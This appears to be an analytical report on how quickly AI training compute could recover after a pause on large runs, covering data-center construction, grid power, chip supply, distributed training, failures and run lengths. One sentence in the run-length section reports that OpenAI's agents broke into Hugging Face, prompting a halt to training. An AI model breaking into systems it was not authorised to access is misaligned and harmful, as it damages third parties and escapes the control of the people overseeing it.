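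The two Colossus sites allow a rough test of the rule, since the same company built both. The first took four months to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents. The second took 15 and a half months to reach 1.1 million, at a cost of about $36 billion. The second site was 11 times as large and took 11 and a half months longer, almost exactly as the rule predicts. But this is a single comparison, and the second site took less time than the two to three years in the table. Abilene, which cost about $31 billion, fits the table better. It took almost two and a half years to reach its current size after construction began in the second quarter of 2024. These times run from the start of construction, whereas Epoch AI's lead times include planning, so the full lead times were longer.

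The slowdown that Epoch AI predicted has not yet appeared in the largest sites. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 would grow to about 1.4 million by late November 2026, when Colossus 2 had 1.475 million. Longer lead times don't have to slow growth if developers start earlier and build several sites at once. Growth may still slow in the next few years. In June, Epoch AI's list of sites implied a record of 3.7 million in January 2028, compared with about 5 million if the record kept doubling every seven months.

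Epoch AI had doubts about the rule from the start and thought the effect might be only four months per tenfold increase. A developer can begin the permit process before it has funding, and a government could shorten the wait with a crash program and very large upfront spending. Robots might one day speed up construction. Investors might also find ways to judge returns before a model is on the market, and then they would not need to wait between stages.

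The difference is large for the hypothetical developer, which needs a fleet 25 times as large as its old one, or 1.4 factors of ten, to return to the trend if its run share stays the same. The rule adds one year per tenfold increase, so the lead time is 1.4 years longer than for the old fleet. At four months per tenfold increase, it is only about half a year longer.

### Grid connections and gas turbines

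Connecting a data center to power often takes longer than constructing the building. The utility has to study how a large new customer would affect the grid, and it may need to build lines and substations before connecting them. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a data center grew from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, and Ohio's largest utility stopped taking requests. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas.

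Not everyone in these queues will build. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 GW of this as phantom demand from data centers. A Texas law now requires applicants to show that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept limits on their power use when the grid needs it. Speculative requests have begun to slow. These figures predate the hold that Texas placed on data center approvals in August 2026. Such a hold delays even well-prepared projects if they still need approval.

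People involved in the Abilene site told The Information that the Texas grid could supply only eight buildings there until new transmission lines were ready, which would take several years. An OpenAI manager said transformers were so hard to get that the company had almost considered assembling its own.

The makers of this equipment have long backlogs. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold their main product lines three to four years ahead, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. One small component that large transformers can't ship without now takes three to five years to get. Expanding a factory takes two to three years, so supply will grow slowly. Buyers hold their places in the queue with advance payments, and if one drops out, the manufacturer gives the slot to the next. A developer that cancelled its orders at the start of a pause could therefore have to wait years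 for equipment when it wanted to build again, even if the pause was short.

Many developers avoid the grid queue by generating power on site, usually from natural gas. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), at least three of the seven US sites in Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, will do so. But the most efficient gas turbines, which the US grid relies on heavily, have lead times of up to seven years. Crusoe, the company building the Abilene site, instead bought turbines derived from aircraft engines. It received a permit for a 360 MW plant six days after applying.

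On-site gas can get the first buildings running early, but so far it has not been the quicker way to a full gigawatt. Crusoe's first two buildings at Abilene were operating 12 months after vertical construction began, faster than any other project Cleanview had measured. Then problems with power and cooling took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter. The third and fourth buildings were due to be finished in March 2026 but were still not online in June. The New Carlisle site, which relies on the grid, passed 1 GW in March 2026, months before Abilene did. Including its gas plants, a Crusoe data center costs $19.2 billion per gigawatt before chips, compared with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical data center.

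Gas plants also need fuel and permits. At the Stargate site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, the original plan was to run two gas plants, each just below the pollution limit at which stricter rules apply. State regulators doubted that the plants would stay below it. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the applications and chose fuel cells, which emit much less but also run on gas. But the state refused to let the gas pipeline cross public land, and federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029, although in June Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI still projects completion in 2028.

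Local opposition was one reason for the delays in New Mexico, and it is growing elsewhere. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported more than ten new proposals for state moratoriums in a single month. These proposals have blocked little construction so far. Maine came closest to a statewide ban, but its governor vetoed the bill, and the state had less than 5 MW of planned data centers. If opposition keeps growing during a pause, sites that still lack permits could be harder to build by the time the pause ends.

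Companies can shorten the wait for power by agreeing to cut a data center's consumption during the 1 to 5 percent of the time when demand on the grid is highest, in exchange for power that would otherwise be unavailable. They can also pay for a new power plant on the grid, as Meta has done with the utility Entergy. More efficient chips help too, because they do more computing with the same electricity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten. The maximum power one site can get is a separate limit, which affects how many chips can work on one training run.

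### Chips arrive at a yearly rate

A data center with power still needs chips before it can train AI. An AI chip combines a processor and stacks of fast memory in a single package. Different factories make the processors and the memory, and packaging them requires its own equipment. Whichever of these three steps has the least capacity limits how many finished chips the industry can deliver in a year.

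Processor factories are slow to expand. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, produced 1 to 2 million H100s in 2024. A chip maker can increase its output by installing new machines in an existing factory, which takes about two years. The machines, which come largely from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the factory then needs time to install them and reach a high share of working chips. A new factory takes four to five years. TSMC's plant in Arizona takes about three years to construct, and permits and preparation can add more time.

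Epoch AI estimates in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown 3.3x a year since 2022. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. To keep up that rate in 2026, they would have to deliver another 46 million, more than twice the total for all previous years.

As a result, a developer that receives no chips for two years misses most of the chips it would otherwise have owned. Suppose a pause stops deliveries to the hypothetical developer for 24 months. Its fleet had been growing 2.5x a year, so it ends the pause with 1 million H100-equivalents, compared with 6.25 million without the pause. Just before the pause, chips were arriving at a rate of

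1 million × ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 million a year.

The time the developer needs to get the missing 5.25 million depends on what the factories did in the meantime. The table is based on the developer receiving the same share of their output as before.

| Chip factories | Deliveries when the pause ends | Time to reach 6.25 million |
|---|---|---|
| Keep expanding 2.5x a year throughout | 5.7 million a year | 8 months |
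| Stop expanding during the pause, then resume | 0.92 million a year | 24 months |
| Stop expanding for good | 0.92 million a year | 5.7 years |

Even in the best case, the developer is still behind its old path after 8 months. Without the pause, its fleet would have reached 11.5 million chips by then, and it has a little over half that many. The gap stays at 5.25 million chips but becomes a smaller share of the total as the fleet grows. After two years of deliveries, the developer has about 86 percent of the chips it would have had.

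The best case also requires someone else to buy the chips during the pause. If only one country stopped deliveries, customers elsewhere might keep the factories busy. If every country did, chip makers would have little reason to expand, and the middle row would be more realistic. In that row the developer's fleet stays two years behind permanently, as in Stein-Perlman's resumption model.

Manufacturers or developers could also store chips during the pause. If there were enough finished buildings, 5 million chips could then go into service within months, limited by how fast they could be installed. But someone would have to pay for chips that bring in no revenue and become outdated in storage.

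### What a developer can finish during a pause

If a pause forbids only large training runs, companies can keep building, powering and equipping data centers, and the sites already under construction would add substantial capacity. In the September version of its data, Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the sites it tracks at 13.9 million H100-equivalents, and projects 43.4 million a year later and 60.7 million after two years.

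That is a factor of 3.1 in the first year but only 1.4 in the second. Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started, so the projections leave out some of the later growth. They therefore show roughly what would have happened if a pause starting in September 2026 had banned new construction sites but let builders finish existing ones. Capacity would still have grown about 4.4x in 24 months. The projections are probably somewhat optimistic. Projected IT power for the beginning of November was 16.7 GW, but Epoch AI's figure in late November was 15.7 GW, even though its list had grown to 99 sites. Still, growth of around 4x is not far below the 6.25x that the hypothetical developer gets over two years at 2.5x a year.

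A stricter pause might also prohibit the installation of AI chips but allow other construction. A data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion pays for computing hardware. A developer could therefore prepare the site, power supply and cooling for about a third of the full cost. These steps also have the longest and least predictable delays. After the pause ended, the developer would need about five months to fit out the first buildings, provided it could get the chips.

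A finished shell can become outdated, however. Core Scientific, a data center company, had to redesign parts of its site in Denton, Texas, partly because Nvidia had changed the design of its GB200 systems, and the redesign contributed to a delay. After a two-year pause, a developer might have to refit a building's power and cooling for newer chips. During the pause, it would also have to finance buildings that earned nothing. A company might do this for a few months if it knew when the pause would end, but it probably wouldn't do so for years without knowing whether the pause would end at all.

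If a pause also stopped construction, a developer could still buy land, apply for permits, wait in the grid queue and, if the rules allowed it, keep its equipment orders. This preparation costs little compared with construction and can save years, because the wait for a grid connection is often longer than construction takes.

| What may continue during the pause | State of a new site when it ends | Time until it can be used for training |
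|---|---|---|
| Everything except large training runs | Operating, with chips that serve customers | Probably days or weeks |
| Construction, but no installation of AI chips | Shell, power and cooling ready | About 5 months, if chips are available |
| Only permits, grid applications and equipment orders | Land with approved power | About 12 months for the first buildings, at Abilene's pace |
| None of these | A plan | 1 to 3.6 years of construction to reach 1 GW, after any wait for permits and power |

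The capacity a developer could add during a pause also depends on the pause's length. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a developer that started one in the first weeks of a 24-month pause could have it ready near the end. In a six-month pause, nearly all the data centers that opened by the end would already have been under construction when the pause began, and a developer could add to them only by renting capacity or converting buildings that already had power.

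## How many chips can work on one run

A developer that leaves a pause with 16 million H100-equivalents may not be able to use them all to train one model. In conventional training, the chips constantly exchange results. This is easiest at a single site, but the power one site can get is limited. As more chips share the same work, each has less to compute between exchanges, and chip failures interrupt the run more often. To return to the trend after 24 months, the hypothetical developer needs 5 million H100-equivalents on one run, 25 times as many as before.

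### Power at one site

According to Epoch AI, the largest operating site in November 2026 was New Carlisle, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 was second with 946 MW. The largest campus under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. New Carlisle should grow to 1,925 MW the same year, and Meta's Hyperion site to 1,632 MW.

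The computing power a gigawatt supports depends on the chips. At Abilene, a gigawatt of IT power runs about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's projections for 2028 imply 2.3 million per gigawatt at Hyperion but only 0.9 million at New Carlisle. At Abilene's ratio, 5 million H100-equivalents would need 4 GW, far more than any site on Epoch AI's list will have. At Hyperion's ratio, they would need 2.2 GW, nearly all of Fairwater Wisconsin's power.

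Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. If the hypothetical developer could use a site like that for a single run, it would train on about 18 times as many chips as before the pause. But one run may not be able to use the whole site. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one data center, whether or not a network joins them. Several companies may also share a site, as SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic do at Colossus 2.

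A 5 GW campus would remove this limit for a few years, but it would be hard to build in the United States. John Ketchum, the head of the country's largest utility, NextEra, said in 2024 that some places could readily take one gigawatt but that finding room for five would "take some work". The highest-capacity US transmission lines carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, so one campus could use most of a line's capacity. New lines take around ten years to build, and landowners have held up a planned line between Kansas and Indiana for more than a decade.

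A developer could build a power plant next to the campus instead. The best precedent is a 3.6 GW gas plant in Florida, which took five years to finish after receiving its permit. Only one other plant of similar size had been built in 25 years. Utilities also hesitate to invest in lines and plants for one enormous customer, because demand for AI might fall or the customer might go bankrupt. And the grid has to stay stable when a load as large as a city's changes suddenly. At the typical $44 billion per gigawatt, the campus would cost about $220 billion.

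In *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* (2025), Bye expected the United States to have at most three 5 GW campuses by 2030, and possibly none. Nobody had yet built a 1 GW site, and she expected between a handful and a few dozen of those by 2030. Three sites have already passed 1 GW of facility power, so that part of her forecast may prove too low. Her doubts about 5 GW still hold, since the largest site under construction is less than half that size. Crusoe says it has designed a 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming to grow to 10 GW, but it has not said that it has the power for that.

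### How chips share the work

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how to adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that it does better on that data, and apply the adjustments. Engineers call these adjustments gradients. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four ways to divide a step among chips.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups exchange gradients once per step, and each group has to receive about two numbers per parameter.

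In pipeline parallelism, chips hold different layers of the model and pass their results to the chips holding the next layer. Later chips are idle until the first results reach them, so engineers cut the batch into small pieces and send them through one after another. A simple pipeline with p stages and m pieces is idle for a fraction (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m) of the time. Eight stages are idle 47 percent of the time with 8 pieces, but only 10 percent with 64.

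Tensor parallelism divides the matrix multiplications inside a layer among chips. The chips have to combine their results after every one or two multiplications, so developers use it only over very fast links, such as Nvidia's NVLink. Some models have layers that contain many alternative blocks, called experts. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips, and the data has to travel to the experts chosen for it and back.

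Large runs combine these methods, because the number of chips is the product of the number of ways each method splits the work. Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, used 64-way data parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 8-way tensor parallelism, so its training ran on 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs.

According to *Agora* (2026), which proposes a way to train over the internet, conventional training relies on identical chips, hardware that seldom fails, and a fast network with a fixed layout. This is because all the chips have to finish a step before any can begin the next.

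A larger batch gives more chips something to do in each step, but only up to a point. A common approximation, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, take from earlier work, is

progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch ÷ batch).

At the critical batch size, each training step makes half the maximum possible progress. Doubling the batch from there raises this to two thirds, so each step takes twice the computation for a third more progress. The critical batch size grows as a model improves, but researchers disagree about how fast, and the growth rate affects the size of future runs more than almost anything else.

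### Training across several sites

Data parallelism is the easiest method to use over long distances, because it needs only one exchange per step. Google used it to train Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings. In May 2025, Nvidia tested it on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind has also trained models across multiple campuses. Google has a strong reason to do this, because in early June 2026 it had more than a dozen operating sites on Epoch AI's list, and the largest had only about 310,000 H100-equivalents.

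Other companies are also preparing to train across multiple data centers. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to link its data centers.

Epoch AI worked out how a 10 GW training run could be spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would use 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity from an existing gas plant, and 4,800 km of optical fiber would connect the sites. Together, the sites would hold about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. At 30 percent utilization, these GPUs could perform 5e28 FLOP in 100 days, more than three times the 1.5e28 that the hypothetical developer needs to return to the trend.

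The run would process 2,000 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) in batches of 1.1 billion, or about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second per step, about 5 percent, for sites to exchange gradients. Signals would take 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Sending the gradients of a model with 72 trillion parameters would take most of the remaining time, even over links of 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. In the worst case, the exchanges would add five days to the run.

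The calculation depends heavily on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller models. The Chinese model DeepSeek v3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches that small, the same run would need 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each, and a 0.22-second exchange after each step could lengthen the run by up to 80 percent. The developer could shorten the exchange by buying more bandwidth, but nothing it could buy would reduce the 24 milliseconds.

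Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses until they need around 10 GW. Using several sites means relying on long links that can fail, dealing with many permit offices, and coordinating software across sites. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest run in late 2027 would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which a single site could probably provide. After a pause, a developer might use several sites instead. If its fleet had grown across many sites, no single campus would be large enough for a trend-size run, and the developer could have laid the fiber connecting its sites during the pause, since that requires no training.

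Sites can also synchronize less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's developers trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cut the required bandwidth by a factor of 500 and made the model only slightly worse.

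The loss grows with the number of copies. Going from one copy to eight has the same effect on the model as dividing its training compute by 1.5. If each doubling of the number of copies has the same effect, the divisor would be about 1.14 for two copies, about 1.8 for 23 and about 6 for 10,000. A developer with two or three large campuses would lose little compared with what it gained by doubling or tripling the size of its run.

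*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a larger loss in quality from a run on three supercomputers with different hardware. Communication took only 6 percent of the time when the machines synchronized every 1,000 steps. But after 20,000 steps the model had a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained in the ordinary way. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The test used one small model, and results at frontier scale could be better or worse.

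Google has developed a version in which the sites don't have to wait for one another. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), separate groups of chips called learners train at their own speed and send pieces of their models to a central program. The program needs pieces from only a minimum number of learners before it combines them, so a slow or broken learner doesn't stop the others. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data. Google found that the resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, but its tests used thousands of chips rather than millions.

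Volunteers and small companies have used related methods to train over the ordinary internet. According to Epoch AI, their largest pre-training runs as of December 2025 had used between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier runs. These projects had grown about 20x a year since 2020. Even at that rate, they would need five and a half years to catch up with frontier training.

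Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pre-training. Many chips can generate attempts at tasks using a copy of the model that is two to five steps out of date, while others calculate the updates. In INTELLECT-2, a run by the company Prime Intellect with more than 800 machines, generating attempts used four times as much compute as calculating the updates. If a large part of the first run after a pause is reinforcement learning, the power available at one site limits the run's size much less.

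### When more chips stop helping

Even with unlimited power at one site, moving data would eventually slow a run down. A chip must load numbers from memory before multiplying them. An H100 can do about 300 8-bit multiplications in the time it takes to load one byte, so it stays busy only if it uses each number many times. To stay busy while multiplying two square matrices, it needs each to have at least about 900 rows and columns. If more chips share the work, each gets smaller matrices. Halving the sides cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data by only a factor of four, so below a certain size the chip spends most of its time waiting. Chips also have to wait for data from other chips, which arrives over links slower than memory.

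Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a model of these delays and searched for the best way to divide runs of different sizes. They assumed that

- the run lasts three months;
- the developer follows the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding that compute is best spent on about 20 tokens of data per parameter;
- the batch is about 4 million tokens and the model has about 100 layers, or both grow at similar rates;
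- each multiplication and the communication that goes with it take at least 9 microseconds;
- chips never fail.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that, with H100s in servers of eight, utilization drops below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain when a training run reaches about 2e28 FLOP. For sparse models, which use only some of their experts for each token, the threshold is about 7e28 FLOP. They warn that some of their estimates could be off by a factor of 10 to 100, because the results depend on the square of several uncertain quantities.

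Beyond the threshold, a developer can still make the run larger, but less efficiently. Utilization typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling the chips increases compute by a factor of 1.6 or 1.7.

The trend-size run of 1.5e28 FLOP is just below the threshold for H100s. If the model is right, data movement would not prevent the hypothetical developer from returning to the trend after 24 months. But it would lower the maximum run sizes calculated for moving all installed chips into training. With a fleet of 16 million chips, that maximum was 4.8e28 FLOP, and on H100s a run that large would have lower utilization than the assumed 35 percent.

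### The time floor

Training also has a minimum duration, because each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. Chips can share the work within a step, but they can't do the next step early. So

shortest duration = number of steps × shortest time per step,

where the number of steps is the number of tokens divided by the batch size.

A model that trains on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 60 million takes 250,000 steps. These numbers are close to those of DeepSeek v3, which took about 235,000 steps. If each step takes at least 2 seconds, the run takes at least 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days, however many chips the developer adds. The 2 seconds are an assumption, since the real minimum depends on the model and the network.

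If the hypothetical developer's 100-day run had 250,000 steps, each step took about 35 seconds. With 25 times as many chips, the developer could repeat the run in 4 days if speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, but the floor is 5.8 days. If the developer instead used 25 times the compute on a larger run, the Chinchilla rule would give a model with five times the parameters and five times the data. With the same batch size, that run would have 1.25 million steps and a floor of 29 days. If the batch grew with the square root of the data, as the research behind Epoch AI's 10 GW example suggests, the floor would be 13 days. Both are well under 100 days, so the floor doesn't prevent a trend-size run of ordinary length. It does limit how quickly the developer could complete several successive runs to make up for lost time.

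For extremely large runs, the floor becomes a limit on size. Call the number of parameters N, the batch size B, the number of layers L and the minimum delay t. With 20 tokens per parameter, the run has 20N ÷ B steps. Each layer in the model has two matrix multiplications, and the data passes through them once forward and once backward, so a step takes at least 4 × L × t. The run therefore takes at least

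(20N ÷ B) × 4 × L × t.

With 100 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the shortest step takes 3.6 milliseconds. About 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, that is enough data for a model with about 440 trillion parameters (N). Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so with 20 tokens per parameter the total is 120N², or about 2e31 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this limit a latency wall. Adding chips doesn't raise it, because the minimum time per step stays the same.

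A developer could avoid the wall by training a very large model on less data, but Epoch AI doesn't consider this plausible because the model would be worse than one the same compute could have produced. In any case, the wall only affects runs more than a thousand times the size of the trend run, so it doesn't matter for a pause of a few years.

### Newer hardware and larger batches

A newer chip doesn't automatically allow larger runs. In the model, utilization starts to fall at 3e27 FLOP with V100s, Nvidia's chips from 2017, and at 3e28 with their successor, the A100. With the H100 it starts to fall slightly earlier, at 2e28, because the chip's arithmetic speed improved more than its memory and network speeds. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph changed the H100 system in their simulation, they found that faster connections help more.

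| System | Largest efficient three-month run, dense model |
|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2e28 FLOP |
| The same, with all delays ten times shorter | 1e29 FLOP |
| The same, with NVLink speed between all chips | 4e29 FLOP |
| NVLink speed between all chips and ten times shorter delays | 5e31 FLOP |

Current systems have moved some way toward the third row. Nvidia's GB200 racks connect 72 GPUs through NVLink instead of 8. If the efficient limit had risen to 4e29 FLOP, the hypothetical developer's training runs, growing 5x a year from 1.5e28 FLOP, would take another two years to reach it. Delays are harder to reduce. They have fallen more slowly than any other important measure of hardware performance since 2017, according to Epoch AI, and a tenfold reduction is perhaps the most that today's technology allows.

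Larger batches could raise the limits much further. In a simplified version of the model, both the efficient limit and the latency wall grow with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. DeepSeek v3's largest batches were about 16 times the baseline of 4 million tokens. If batches that large worked as well for a dense model with the same number of layers, both limits would be about 250 times higher. But DeepSeek v3 is a sparse model, which cancels part of this gain because each expert gets only a fraction of the batch.

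The point at which utilization starts to fall depends heavily on how fast the batch can grow. With a growth rate that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, it is about 3e30 FLOP instead of 2e28. An earlier estimate from DeepSeek puts it at 3e33, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. They also think that wider models with fewer layers would help, but they found little research on how much worse such models would be. A pause could give researchers time to study batch growth and wider models at smaller scales, although they couldn't confirm the results at full scale until it ended.

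### Failures and checkpoints

The data-movement model leaves out broken hardware, which is a daily problem in large runs. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 failures in 54 days. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* converts this to one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure every 30 minutes, and one with a million chips has a failure every 3 minutes. In a conventional run, a single failure can stop all the other chips.

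Developers protect a run with checkpoints, which are saved copies of its current state. After a failure, they replace the broken hardware, load the last checkpoint and continue from there. Saving more often means that a failure destroys less work, but it also takes more time. If each save takes c seconds, the developer saves every t seconds, and failures come F seconds apart on average, the fraction of time lost is about

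c ÷ t + t ÷ (2F).

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the work lost in failures, which on average happen halfway between two checkpoints. The loss is smallest, at √(2c ÷ F), when t = √(2cF). For Llama 3.1, Epoch AI estimates that a save took 2.5 seconds, so the best interval was about 4 minutes, with a loss of 2.1 percent.

Saving to the memory of other GPUs is faster than saving to storage, and Epoch AI estimates that it takes about 0.32 seconds. The table shows the formula's results for both methods if these times stay the same as the cluster grows.

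| Chips in the run | Time between failures | Time lost, saving to storage | Time lost, saving to GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 2% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 5% | 2% |
| 1 million | 3 minutes | 17% | 6% |
| 5 million | 36 seconds | 37% | 13% |

The losses grow with the square root of the number of chips, so a larger cluster still gets more done. Failures would stop progress only if they happened about as often as the system could save its work. Epoch AI estimates that this would occur at around 70 million GPUs when saving to storage and 560 million when saving to GPU memory. If the model grows along with the cluster, as it would in practice, the limit rises into the billions.

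The formula omits restart time. Epoch AI roughly estimates that loading a checkpoint from storage took Meta 5 minutes, and a cluster of a million chips would usually have another failure within that time. A run of this size therefore needs a faster method, in which a spare server copies the lost state directly from another GPU's memory. Keeping three copies instead of two makes it extremely unlikely that all of them are lost at once. Even if each repair took a day, about 480 spare servers would be enough for a million GPUs, less than half a percent of the cluster. Google has described using a similar method for Gemini, but Epoch AI knew of no other developer that had demonstrated it.

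Very large synchronous runs look less promising in Google's simulations. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* assumes one interruption per chip per year, almost six times Epoch AI's rate, and tens of seconds to reorganize the cluster after each one. With 2.4 million chips in one synchronous run, the simulated cluster did useful work only 40 percent of the time, or 18 percent if the run could not continue on fewer chips after a failure. Dividing the same chips among 16 independent learners raised the share of useful time to 86 percent.

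Much of the disagreement comes from the assumed failure rate. At Epoch AI's rate, 5 million chips would fail about as often as 880,000 chips in Google's simulation. Google's results for a cluster of that size imply that one synchronous run would do useful work a little over 60 percent of the time, and a run with eight learners about 90 percent. The hypothetical developer's run before the pause would have done useful work about 96 percent of the time. If the developer expanded the run to 5 million chips without changing its methods, utilization would fall from 35 to about 23 percent, and the jump factor from 25 to about 16. Newer chips as reliable as H100s would reduce the loss because the run would need fewer of them.

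Using eight learners would avoid most of this loss. But if that really harms the model as much as a 1.5-fold cut in training compute, the developer would gain almost nothing from the change. The Google team found that its models were about as good as conventional ones, which suggests the harm is smaller. Nobody has published a test with millions of real chips, and nobody could do one during a pause on large runs.

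## How long a training run lasts

A developer can also enlarge a run by training for longer. If the hypothetical developer trains for 200 days instead of 100, the run performs twice as many operations without extra chips, buildings or power, but the model is finished 100 days later.

A developer in a hurry can instead stop at 30 days and accept 30 percent of the compute. If its fleet quadrupled each year during the 24-month pause and its run share is still 20 percent, its jump factor is 4.8 instead of 16. By the lag formula, the run's size is about 12 months behind the trend instead of 3, but the run finishes 70 days sooner.

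A developer has to choose the length of a training run before starting it, because the best model size depends on the total compute. If the developer plans for 100 days and stops after 30, it has a full-size model trained on only 6 tokens per parameter, instead of the 20 that the Chinchilla rule recommends. Under that rule, a model with about 55 percent of the parameters, trained on about 55 percent of the planned data, would have used the same 30 percent of the compute and performed better.

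### Run lengths so far

Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4x a year (90 percent confidence interval 1.3x to 1.5x), based on 38 language models that were each among the five largest by compute when they came out. Among notable AI models of all kinds, which include several of the largest runs of their time, it found growth of only 1.2x a year since 2010.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Length of run |
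|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1e23 | 15 days |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 6.3e23 | 38 days |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5e24 | 64 days |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | 100 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 89 days |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5e26 | 90 days |

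Among these models, all of the increase in training time came before 2024, and nearly all of it before GPT-4. Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in slightly less time, so the increase in compute came entirely from more and faster chips. Developers with less compute have had the longest recent runs. Falcon-180B trained for 180 days with about a fifth of GPT-4's compute, and LG's EXAONE 4.0 trained for 133 days with less than 1 percent of Grok 3's. These developers may have trained longer to make up for a shortage of chips.

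Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. More recently, run length has grown 1.4x a year and compute 5x a year, so longer runs account for about a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing replaced that growth, compute would grow 3.6x a year instead of 5x. Over 24 months, the trend would rise 13-fold instead of 25-fold, so a developer would have less to catch up on after a pause.

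If run lengths keep growing at 1.4x a year, the training runs of a developer that never paused would last 196 days by the end of the 24 months. The hypothetical developer could match the trend with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents instead of 5 million if it also trained for 196 days.

OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The article doesn't say how long the run lasted, so we can't work out its total compute. The same GPUs do six times as much work in 180 days as in 30.

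*Olmo 3* (2025) gives a detailed timetable for a much smaller open model, with 32 billion parameters. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the reasoning model. The first stage of pre-training took 44.5 days, and two shorter stages brought the pre-training total to about 47. Post-training took another 9 days, including about 5 days of reinforcement learning, and the team lost at least one of those 5 to instability. After releasing the model, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

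Those 21 days of reinforcement learning lasted nearly half as long as the first pre-training stage but used only about 12 percent as much GPU time. Reinforcement learning can therefore add weeks to a run without adding much compute. The extra training didn't delay the first model, which the team had already released. Once a pause ends, a developer could likewise release a model after a short period of reinforcement learning and then continue to train it.

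Interruptions also lengthen a run without making it larger. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. It restarted one large run on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose how long that run had already lasted or how much longer it would take.

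### The longest run worth starting

If computers keep improving, a very long computation can finish sooner if it starts later. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath et al., 1999) works this out for scientists with a fixed budget, assuming that computing speed doubles every 18 months. Suppose a calculation would take 40 months on a computer bought today. A scientist who waits 25 months and then buys a computer 2.6 times as fast finishes at about the same time. For a longer calculation, the same wait saves time. The best waiting time depends on the length of the job, and is zero for jobs shorter than 26 months (18 ÷ ln 2), the time in which speed grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72. *Computational Asteroseismology* gives the rule that nobody should start a computation longer than this on present machines.

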